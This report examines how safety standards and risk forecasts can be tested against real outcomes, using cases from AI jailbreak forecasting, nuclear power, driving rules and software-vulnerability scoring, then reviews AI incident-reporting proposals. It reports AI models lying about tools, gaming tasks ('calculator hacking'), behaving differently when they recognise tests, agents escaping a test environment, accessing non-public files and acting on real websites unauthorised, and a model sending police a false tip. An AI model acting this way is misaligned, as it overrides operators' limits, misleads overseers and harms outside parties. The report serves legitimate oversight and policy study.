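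| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fitted such a line to the ten most dangerous prompts in each test set. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They based each forecast on between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts and checked it on up to 90,000 others. When they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the observed probability. Across all settings, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method.

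An error of that size matters less when the probabilities are tiny than when they are larger. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information about the substance. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the most dangerous prompt would succeed on more than half of attempts.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

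Risk can also accumulate when no single prompt is dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 86%. Forecasts made from 1,000 prompts were wrong about this combined risk by a factor of about 20 on average.

All of these deployments were simulated, and the prompts used to make the forecasts came from the same source as the prompts used to check them. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, and people find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues did not test whether their forecasts stay accurate under such changes.

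### OpenAI's forecasts for a released model

OpenAI has compared forecasts with what its models did in real use. In December 2025, its researchers described "production evaluations", tests built from users' conversations, and later work used them to make forecasts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies became the forecast. After release, the same grader examined the new model's real conversations.

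The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The last column is the rate for GPT-5.2, the model it replaced.

| Misbehaviour | Predicted | Observed | Observed / predicted | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 65.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.7 | 244.0 |
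| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 267.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 11.0 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate. The forecast for lying about tools was especially good, because the rate had tripled since the previous model. But the observed rate was above the forecast in 12 categories and below it in seven. For the 11 kinds of harmful content and conversation, the observed rates add up to 41% more than predicted, so a company that relied on these forecasts would have underestimated the harm.

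The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the real product. Much of it remained when they had the new model continue its own real conversations in the simulation, so the choice of conversations could not fully explain the error. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

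A forecast should also beat the simple guess that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had registered the prediction that their method would beat this guess, but it didn't. The method was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

The simulation did better where rates had changed by at least half, beating a guess of "no change" in eight of 11 categories. That is encouraging, but the comparison favors the simulation, because a guess of "no change" is bound to do badly in categories that changed, and nobody knows before release which ones will. A fairer measure is whether the forecast gets the direction of change right. For nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had produced failures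 before, were right in 16.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two errors, one of which had made the older tests look worse than they were. The forecasts' advantage over the older tests was not statistically significant in the first version (p = 0.13), strongly significant in the second (p = 0.006) and borderline after the corrections (p = 0.047). The researchers say the last result should not count as confirmation.

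Models can often recognise a test, which is one reason to prefer real conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a traditional evaluation would underestimate its failure rate. Some traditional tests are also deliberately harder than normal use, which raises the measured failure rate. Both errors may vary between models, so a company can't correct its test results by multiplying them by a fixed factor.

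The method can miss the rarest harms. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of containing it. The study also excluded business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files, although an AI agent with access to a company's systems can do more damage than a chatbot. For OpenAI's internal programming agents, the researchers had another model imitate the responses of files and network services. A model asked to tell real transcripts from simulated ones picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

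People outside OpenAI can make a rougher forecast. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside auditor could use this approach to check a company's forecast before release, but would still need the company's records to learn what happened afterwards.

### Nuclear power's long comparison

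Nuclear engineers have published predicted accident rates for decades. In probabilistic safety assessment, they list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would have to fail next, and combine the probabilities. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compares the predicted rates with the industry's accident history.

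The assessments put the chance of damage to a reactor's core at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor per year. Reactors worldwide had run for a combined 10,000 to 15,000 years, so even the higher rate implies only 1 to 1.5 such events. There were three to five, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one event or three.

The result depends on that choice. With three events observed and 1.5 expected, the ratio is 2, with an interval of 0.4 to 5.8, so the predictions could be right. With five observed and one expected, the ratio is 5, with an interval of 1.6 to 11.7, which excludes 1. The second calculation is hard to defend because one tsunami struck all three reactors and the Poisson distribution assumes independent events.

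The predictions look worse for large releases of radioactivity. The assessments implied about 0.1 such releases, but Sornette and colleagues count two to four. However, one of these was Chernobyl, whose reactor was a different type from the light-water reactors that the predicted rates cover. Sornette and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers.

To get more data, they turned to 99 nuclear incidents that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. They compared the losses with a curve from 1970s safety studies. Losses above $1 billion occurred about 100 times as often as the curve predicted. The incident data came largely from news archives, and the researchers do not consider the database reliable enough to guide policy.

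They then asked how far wrong the underlying assumptions would have to be. In their simplified model, an incident passes through a series of stages. At each one it either stops or, with probability β, gets worse, and the added damage is Λ times as large as at the stage before. They fitted the model to the safety studies' curve and to the actual losses:

| | Chance of escalation (β) | Damage factor (Λ) |
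|---|---|---|
| Safety studies | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Actual losses | 0.95 | 1.10 |

Small differences between these numbers compound over many stages. An incident has a 0.5% chance of escalating 50 times if β is 0.90, and a 7.7% chance if β is 0.95. The average loss is the initial damage multiplied by the sum βΛ + (βΛ)² + (βΛ)³ + …. With the safety studies' values, βΛ is 0.945 and the sum is about 17. Changing only β to 0.95 raises βΛ to 0.9975 and the sum to 399, so an error of five percentage points in the chance of escalation makes the average loss about 23 times as large.

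If Λ is also 1.10, then βΛ is 1.045, so each stage adds more to the average than the one before, and the sum grows without limit. Real losses are limited, but when βΛ is above 1, the average depends almost entirely on the worst physically possible accident, which we can't determine from any record of ordinary incidents.

Better prevention after Chernobyl cut the rate of incidents by about 70%, but Sornette and colleagues found no significant change in the distribution of losses once an incident had begun. A tester who counted only incidents would have seen a large improvement and missed that the remaining incidents were as likely as before to become disasters.

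Small incidents can help measure the chance of escalation if someone records how far each one went before it stopped. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 90% and a 95% chance of escalation at each step requires roughly 240 recorded steps at which an incident could have stopped. An industry can collect that many from minor failures and near misses long before it has enough disasters to count.

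## Comparing written rules with models learned from data

A count of failures can show that a standard predicts badly, but not whether better predictions were possible. A tester can check this by comparing the standard with a model fitted to past failures. If the model predicts many more of the next year's failures than the standard does, the standard leaves useful information unused. If the two do equally well, rewriting the standard may not help much, and the tester might do better to look for new data.

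### A fair contest

The tester must apply the rule and the model to the same systems and, as in any retrospective test, use only information available on the day of the decision. A model that predicts recalls from company records will seem more accurate than it is if those records include the letter announcing the recall. Written rules can benefit from hindsight too, because committees revise them after failures, so the tester should use the version in force at the time.

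If a learned model predicts outcomes better than written rules that use the same inputs, this suggests that the experts who wrote the rules weighted those inputs badly. If the model has extra inputs, its better predictions may only show that the extra data was worth collecting.

The tester should fit the model on earlier cases and test it on later ones, because a regulator doesn't know next year's faults in advance. Splitting the cases at random makes the test too easy. If 30 systems share a faulty component and half of them are in the training data, the model can learn to recognise that component in the other half.

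The last condition is equal inspection effort, because whichever method flags more systems will usually catch more failures.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 systems will fail next year and a regulator can inspect 100. Choosing at random would find five of the failures on average. A written rule and a learned model each sort the systems into three bands:

| Band | Rule: systems | Rule: failures | Model: systems | Model: failures |
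|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 10 | 100 | 22 |
| Medium | 200 | 20 | 200 | 8 |
| Low | 760 | 20 | 700 | 20 |

The rule and the model both have an AUC of 0.70, so they discriminate equally well overall. But inspectors who follow the model visit its high band and find 22 failures. Inspectors who follow the rule visit its 40 high-band systems and then 60 of the 200 in its medium band. If they pick those 60 at random, they find 16 failures in total on average. The rule doesn't rank systems within the medium band, so the total could be anywhere from 10 to 30, depending on which 60 they pick.

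With 240 inspections the order reverses, and the rule finds 30 failures while the model finds about 28. A tester should therefore choose the number of inspections before looking at the results, preferably the number the regulator can afford.

Calibration needs a separate score because a method can rank cases well even when its predicted failure rates are badly wrong. The rule in this example gives no probabilities, so the tester can't score its calibration without first assigning a failure rate to each band. They can calculate those rates from the same earlier cases the model learned from.

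Even a lead of 22 to 16 could be luck. If the same ten failures are on both lists, another 12 are only on the model's list and another six are only on the rule's. The comparison depends on those 18 failures. If the rule and the model were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would still occur about 24% of the time.

### Driving rules against human judgments

In research on automated driving, a rulebook is a set of driving rules ranked by priority. To compare two manoeuvres, a computer finds the most important rule that each one breaks. The manoeuvre whose rule ranks lower is better. If that rule is the same for both, the manoeuvre that breaks it less is better. Hitting a pedestrian is therefore always worse than crossing a lane marking, however far the car strays.

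In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) compared a rulebook with several learned models. Most of the researchers worked for Motional, which develops automated cars. They showed 65 experienced drivers pairs of simulated videos of a car handling the same situation in two ways, and asked which way was more reasonable. The drivers made 40,560 judgments about 1,682 pairs.

The experts who wrote the rulebook had not seen these judgments. The rulebook and the learned models used the same 14 scores, each measuring how badly a manoeuvre broke one rule, so they differed mainly in how they weighed the rules against each other. The researchers tested the learned models on traffic situations they had not used to fit them, but not on later situations.

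The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs, mostly because it set no priority between keeping clear of vehicles on the left and keeping clear of those on the right. The researchers used a small learned decision tree for these pairs. For the rest, the rulebook's ranking matched the majority's in 78.9% of cases.

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested a newer rulebook on the same judgments. The rulebook sorts 19 rules into seven ranked groups. They left out the two groups for progress and comfort because the data did not suit those groups.

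| Method | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Random forest (a vote among many learned decision trees) | 82.3% |
| 2026 rulebook, with thresholds fitted to the data | 81.8% |
| 2026 rulebook | 80.9% |
| Logistic regression (a learned weighted sum of the scores) | 79.1% |
| 2021 rulebook, with a decision tree for the gaps | 78.4% |
| A learned decision tree alone | 76.4% |

Each figure in the table has a spread of about two to three percentage points, so the order of entries with similar figures means little. The 2026 rulebook was not fitted to the judgments, but it had a small advantage because some of its rules came from the earlier paper, which had already described several weaknesses that the judgments exposed.

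The typical annotator matched the majority 84.1% of the time. This slightly overstates their agreement, because each person's own votes counted toward the majority. Still, a rulebook that differs from the majority in about 20% of cases is not much worse than a typical annotator, who differs in about 16%.

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the rulebook's disagreement to this variation between people, but the variation can't explain all of it. In the earlier study, the 2021 rulebook and its decision tree were wrong on 13% of the pairs where more than 90% of annotators had made the same choice, compared with 7% for the random forest.

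One of these errors came from too much caution. The rulebook ranked a lane change higher because it kept the car well clear of a pedestrian who was not on the road, but all 14 annotators preferred the car that stayed in its lane. In another pair, one manoeuvre went slightly onto the wrong side of the road, and the other passed much too close to a vehicle. All 14 annotators preferred the first manoeuvre, although it broke the more important rule. A strict order of priority ranks that manoeuvre as worse, however small the breach.

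The learned models made a worse kind of mistake. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and both the random forest and logistic regression rated hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable. Of the 34 annotators, 29 disagreed. Accuracy counts this error the same as a misjudged lane change. Helou and colleagues argue that the rulebook may be safer than even the random forest, because it can never rate a collision as more reasonable than a lesser breach.

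### How the definition of a breach changes the verdict

When a car is too close to another vehicle for part of a manoeuvre, the rule "keep a safe distance" could be scored by the largest shortfall in the gap or by the sum of the shortfalls at every moment. In an invented example, one car is 0.5 m too close at a single moment, and another is 0.2 m too close at each of ten moments. The first car has the larger maximum shortfall (0.5 against 0.2), but the second has the larger sum (2.0 against 0.5). Which car scores worse therefore depends on the formula, even though the rule's wording stays the same.

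Chang and colleagues found that switching from the worst violation to the sum of violations changed six preferences and left overall agreement at about 81%. The original rule required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. When the researchers checked only the car's centre, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell to 79%.

Researchers can also choose from many written rules when making the comparison. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) applied 33 published measures of driving safety, including versions of UN Regulation 157 and the Fuzzy Safety Model, to the same recordings of cars following one another. On an index where 1 means full agreement and 0 means none, pairs of measures averaged 0.65. A learned model could therefore easily outperform one measure but not another.

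None of these results shows which method prevents crashes. The annotators judged simulations in which other road users did not react to the car, and it was not always clear from the videos whether the car had hit anything. People may also prefer a slightly more dangerous manoeuvre because it looks natural. The 14 annotators who thought the lane change unnecessary may have been right, but only crash records could show whether the extra distance protects pedestrians.

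### Software flaws and later attacks

Cybersecurity allows written rules and learned models to be compared against real outcomes. Researchers publish tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) each year, more than any organisation can investigate at once. Many organisations rely on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula written by experts that scores each flaw from 0 to 10.

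Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the calculation. For a flaw whose effects stay within one part of a system, version 3 adds two numbers and caps the total at 10:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack route × complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

*C*, *I* and *A* are the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. An analyst chooses a category for each item, and the standard turns the category into a number. A flaw has an exploitability of 3.89 if it is easy to attack over the internet without a password or help from the user. If it also does the most damage in *C*, *I* and *A*, its impact is 5.87. The total rounds to 9.8, and every flaw with the same categories gets that score.

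CVSS's designers built it to measure severity, not to forecast exploitation. Poor forecasts would therefore show that organisations are mistaken to use severity to guess which flaws attackers will use next, but not that the severity scores themselves are wrong.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a learned model that estimates, every day, the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST publishes both EPSS and CVSS. According to *SecScore* (2024), EPSS grew from 16 inputs in its first version to 1,477 in its third. The inputs include CVSS ratings, so EPSS has all the information in those ratings and much more.

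In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They selected the top 5% under each system, so that both systems chose the same number of flaws for inspection. They then counted how many of the selected flaws joined the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities within the next 180 days. Flaws already in the catalogue didn't count. The test period began when the developers released the fourth version of EPSS, so the model could not have learned from these flaws before its release.

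| | March to December 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that later joined the catalogue | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, on the EPSS list | 16 | 3 |
| Of these, on the CVSS list | 5 | 4 |
| Possible range for CVSS, depending on ties | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| On neither list | 21 | 6 |

In 2025 a random list would have contained two of the 40. EPSS found 14 that CVSS missed, and CVSS found three that EPSS missed. If the flaws were independent and the two systems equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Martinuz and Ceravolo ran no significance test because the flaws may not be independent. The 2026 result is too small to favour either system.

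Ties decided most of the CVSS list. In 2025, 3,743 flaws scored 9.8, but only 1,678 places were left for them, which the researchers filled in order of publication. The best possible choice among these flaws would have raised the CVSS total only to nine, so EPSS would still have done better at this budget. In 2026, a different way of breaking ties could have changed which system did better.

The date of the decision can also change the result for a single flaw. Seven days after CVE-2025-68613 was published, both systems ranked it in their top 5%. By day 30, another organisation's score of 8.8 had replaced the original CVSS score of 9.9 under the researchers' fixed order of preference, and the flaw dropped off the CVSS list. Meanwhile, its EPSS score had risen from 3.5% to 63.8%. The flaw was added to the catalogue in March 2026.

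That case also shows that a formula doesn't guarantee consistent scores. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional users in which analysts disagreed about how to rate a flaw under CVSS, and even the same analyst's ratings changed over time.

### Why other tests of EPSS disagree

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* makes a much stronger case for the model, though the company helps to develop EPSS and so has an interest in the result. An organisation that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would fix 50.7% of all flaws and 74.6% of those that attackers exploited in the following month. If it used EPSS to choose which flaws to fix, it could cover roughly the same share of exploited flaws by fixing 6% of all flaws.

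But that comparison includes flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and the model uses evidence of past attacks as an input. Predicting that such attacks will continue is easier than predicting new ones. Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded flaws already in the catalogue, which made their test harder and helps to explain why EPSS did less well in it.

A third study, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), found unfavourable results for EPSS. Of the 1,226 flaws it examined from the government catalogue, only 19.9% had reached an EPSS score of 50% in any monthly snapshot before they were added, and 22.4% had no score at all by then. Of 600 flaws in Microsoft products, 13 were in the catalogue, and CVSS had rated 12 of these above 7.

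The 50% mark is a harsh test, however, because a well-calibrated model will give most flaws a low probability when few lead to attacks. CVE-2025-68613 scored only 3.5% but was still in the top 5%. The high CVSS ratings are also less impressive given that the top three of the ten CVSS bands contained more than half of the 600 Microsoft flaws. The missing scores are a more serious problem, since a model is no help with a flaw it has not scored.

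A tester could compare a scheme designed for AI systems with a learned model in the same way. The scheme might score an AI agent by how much the agent can do without approval and which data it can access. The tester would need scores recorded on a given date and a record of later failures that the scheme's developers do not control. The tester would also need scores for systems that did not fail, which an incident database cannot provide.

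### What each approach does better

The case for learned models is strongest where failures are frequent and quickly recorded. A model can combine hundreds of weak signals that no committee could weigh by hand, and its developers can refit it when conditions change. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that the third version of EPSS raised a combined measure of coverage and efficiency from 0.429 to 0.779, where 1 is perfect.

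Refitting the model is also a burden. The third version of EPSS slowly lost a little accuracy over two years, according to Empirical Security, and the company released a fifth in June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a 23% improvement over the fourth version, which Martinuz and Ceravolo tested. A regulator that adopted such a model would have to keep testing new versions.

A new version of a model can also change what an existing policy requires. A chart in *EPSS*, Empirical Security's post about effort and coverage, shows that the number of flaws above a given score changed when the developers added attacks by malware to the training data for version 4. A company that had promised to fix every flaw above a certain score would have had a different number to fix under the same policy.

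Written rules can be applied before any failures have been recorded. This matters for new kinds of AI system, for harms too rare to supply training data, and when the people causing harm change their aims. Hellsten and colleagues studied a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. EPSS gives very low scores to flaws in substation equipment because criminals have trouble making money from them. If a flaw's score stays at 0.1% a month, the chance of exploitation within a year is only about 1.2%. But an attacker who wants to cut off the electricity has a different motive, and the model's usual data may contain few such attacks.

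This advantage is limited, because stable rules hold up after a change only if the considerations they include still matter. CVSS would rate such a flaw as severe whatever the attacker's motive, but a rule written for ordinary software may leave out what matters most in a power station, such as which machines an attacker could reach next.

People can also read a written rule and dispute it. If a rulebook rejects a manoeuvre, an engineer can identify the rule that caused the rejection and propose a different threshold. Koscinski and colleagues note that FIRST does not share the data or source code behind EPSS, although its developers have published their general methods. A company that lost a licence because of such a model would be able to challenge little more than the result.

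Readable rules become hard to write as their number grows. Ranking 14 rules by hand involves 91 pairs, and ranking 19 involves 171. Chang and colleagues rank seven groups of rules instead, which involves only 21 pairs but assumes that the rules within each group belong at a similar level.

### Keeping the rule and fitting its numbers

A hybrid keeps part of the expert rule and learns the rest. The simplest kind keeps the rule's structure and fits its numbers to data, as a regulator could do with the braking delays in a reference driver model. Chang and colleagues did this with their rulebook. Starting with the most important rule, they tried several values for each threshold, such as the minimum distance from a pedestrian, and kept the value that gave the most agreement with people. Agreement on held-out situations rose from 80.9% to 81.8%, which closed about two-thirds of the gap to the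 random forest, though the gain is within the spread of the results. Collisions remained the top priority in the rulebook.

Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering*, applied the idea to a formula for following another car:

acceleration = *a* × [1 − (speed / desired speed)⁴ − (desired gap / actual gap)²]

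Here *a* is the car's maximum acceleration. When both cars travel at the same speed, the desired gap is a small fixed distance plus the driver's preferred time gap multiplied by the speed. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 40 m apart, and the driver behind would like to travel at 30 m/s. With a fixed distance of 2 m, a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s² and a preferred time gap of 1.5 seconds, the formula gives braking of about 0.7 m/s². With a preferred time gap of one second, it gives a very slight acceleration.

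To learn such preferences, the researchers started with many random sets of parameters and used each to predict where a real car would be a moment later. They kept mostly the sets whose predictions came close, then repeated the process at the next moment. They report that the fitted formula reproduced real motorway driving accurately. Purely learned driver models can also imitate people well, but they sometimes crash in situations that are rare in their training data. The original formula rules out collisions by design, but the researchers added random variation to the acceleration, which makes the driving more lifelike but means collisions are no longer strictly ruled out.

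Another kind of hybrid uses a learned model only where the rule gives no answer, as Helou and colleagues did with the 118 pairs their rulebook couldn't rank. An organisation could use EPSS to choose among the thousands of flaws that score 9.8 under CVSS. But in the 2025 contest this method could have found at most nine of the 40 flaws, compared with 16 for EPSS alone, because most of the others had CVSS scores below 9.8 and a tie-break can't move them above higher-scoring flaws.

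Some proposals combine the two scores into one. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), an early paper by the system's developers, discusses multiplying severity by the chance of exploitation, but also suggests keeping them separate because they carry different information. Multiplication would give a flaw with a severity of 10 and a 1% chance of exploitation the same priority as one with a severity of 5 and a 2% chance. That makes sense only if a score of 10 means twice as much harm as a score of 5, but CVSS scores rank severity without measuring the amount of harm. Hellsten and colleagues nevertheless propose two combined scores, while Koscinski and colleagues warn that averaging may make conflicting signals more confusing.

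A safer way to combine written rules with data is to fix the priorities that nobody wants the data to overturn and learn the others. Chang and colleagues kept rules about collisions and other safety-critical matters at the top and let a computer choose the order of the remaining four groups for each traffic situation. Agreement with people rose to about 86%. However, the computer could choose from 24 orders for each situation, with only about 18 pairs of manoeuvres per situation on average, and the researchers describe no held-out pairs for this test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fitting the quirks of a few annotators. A fair comparison with the random forest would need new judgments about the same situations.

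## Deciding what to change in a standard after a test

A test may show that a standard missed an incident or failed to prevent one. The standard's authors need to know why before they rewrite it, because each of the four possible explanations calls for a different remedy.

| Diagnosis | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No rule applied | The event would have stayed outside the rule however severe it became | New scope |
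| The threshold was wrong | The rule covers this kind of event, but the event fell short of a limit | New number |
| Someone ignored a sound rule | The rule applied, and records show that someone did not do what it required | Enforcement |
| Everyone followed the rule and harm came anyway | Records from before the harm show compliance | A different control |

Suppose a rule requires makers of delivery robots to report any collision on a public road that causes more than $10,000 of damage. If a robot does $8,000 of damage on a road, the maker need not report it, and any flaw in the rule is in the threshold. If a robot does $50,000 of damage in a warehouse, the gap is in the scope, because the rule covers only public roads. A maker that doesn't report a $12,000 collision on a road has ignored the rule. Another maker might report such a collision on time, but a second robot with the same software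 fault might then hit a pedestrian a week later. A power to suspend the robots might have prevented the second collision, but a bigger fine for late reports would not have, because the maker reported on time.

Telling whether a rule was ignored or ineffective requires evidence of compliance, which is often missing. California's SB 53 requires companies to keep the safety commitments they publish, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check whether they do. If a serious harm occurred, the state might be unable to tell whether the company had broken its commitments or kept them without preventing the harm.

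A single miss may not require a change to the standard. A trigger with 90% sensitivity misses one incident in ten, and if legislators loosened it after every miss, they would keep raising the false alarm rate.

### Proposals after the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in can be diagnosed in more than one way. The main problem with California's reporting rule was its threshold, since the break-in would probably have been reportable if one person had been injured. But a better reporting rule would not have stopped this break-in, because a report comes after the event. AI Central's commentary *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* quotes a security researcher who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", which suggests that the controls on containment need to change. OpenAI's staff may also have ignored an internal rule when they let the test continue in June, but the outside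 investigators did not examine this.

In September, a think tank proposed seven changes in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. They address different diagnoses:

| Recommendation | What it would address |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Threshold |
| Cover incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Scope |
| Pilot legal protection for companies that report early and candidly | Ignored rules |
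| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Harm despite compliance |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Missing evidence |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible | Missing evidence |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Missing evidence |

The last three would help investigators identify the gap but would not close it themselves. CSET had proposed a separate agency for independent investigations before these incidents. GovAI points out that OpenAI notified European authorities about Hugging Face, but that the EU's rules require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Other companies may therefore not learn how to avoid the same failure.

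In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request concerns incidents in which a model's conduct "could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise" confidential information. Because of the word "could", an incident would count even if no actual harm occurred. But the post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* asks for a duty to monitor models for such conduct and doesn't mention a duty to report it. Unless legislators added a reporting duty, a developer could detect a break-in and have no new obligation to tell the state.

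The Carnegie report of November 2026, by Singer and colleagues, focuses more on whether anyone can verify what companies say. It recommends that California build up the organisations that evaluate AI systems and decide how officials should triage information about incidents. It also describes a dilemma that affects every revision. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

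In October, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. The practices, summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, focus on controls. The agencies advise companies to give agents as little access as possible, restrict which network addresses they can reach, keep logs that agents can't alter, and shut down misbehaving agents automatically. They define a "control incident" as significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the limits an operator has set, whether or not anyone is hurt.

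A company that ignores these practices faces no direct penalty, although National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices are written mainly for AI developers, while the outside organisations that agents had reached were not training or evaluating such agents. The definition also leaves out agents that follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker, so a company whose agent obeys a hidden command in an email would need other guidance.

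California's government made the broadest proposals. In November it recommended that developers report any loss of control, even if it hurts no one, and that the deadline for reporting critical incidents drop from 15 days to 48 hours. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) also lists mandatory independent testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns.

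A 48-hour deadline for notifying those affected would remove less delay than it seems to, because it starts at discovery and cannot shorten detection. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. A 48-hour deadline would have cut the 81-day delay by seven days.

### What legislators have enacted, and who gains

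Little of this was law by early December 2026. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two related bills (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Both may eventually produce better evidence of compliance, but neither changes which incidents must be reported under SB 53.

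The November recommendations go to a legislature that returns on 7 December. As Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a law passed next year would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to bring it into force at once. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has backed the proposals on incident reporting.

At the federal level, AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord in September, and two senators introduced an AI Agent Accountability Act. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities support mandatory incident reporting to Congress, though the president could veto a bill.

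AI Central argues that many of these ideas benefit the largest AI companies, because they can afford the legal and compliance staff that audits and embedded evaluators require more easily than their smaller competitors can. This criticism is stronger for audits than for incident reports, because SB 53 already requires reports only from developers of models trained with an enormous amount of computing power. The article also says that the proposed remedies did not address the faulty test environment that let the agents out. That was a fair criticism in September, but the October practices cover test environments in detail.

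Evaluators would gain business from mandatory testing, and the companies they check would usually pay them. An employee of METR, one such evaluator, told a California hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The November recommendations therefore suggest that the state consider assigning evaluators itself. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These interests and connections don't make the advice wrong, but they are a reason to test each proposal on cases its supporters did not choose.

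### Fitting a rule to the last incident

OpenAI's August definition closely resembles its own break-in at Hugging Face. A definition drawn from one incident will cover that incident but may miss new kinds. A tester can check this by keeping the wording fixed and applying it to incidents that became public later. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the visa case below, and AI Central's *Profitable Panic* describes the others.

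| Incident reported in October 2026 | Does OpenAI's August wording cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent opens non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Probably |
| An Anthropic model files 20 incomplete visa applications on a real US government website | No |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip | No |
| OpenAI agents make unauthorised edits on Wikimedia sites and alter a tool's settings | Probably not |

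The wording probably covers one of the four cases. It doesn't cover either of the two Anthropic cases, which are the fairer test because OpenAI may already have known about the Medicare and Wikimedia cases in August.

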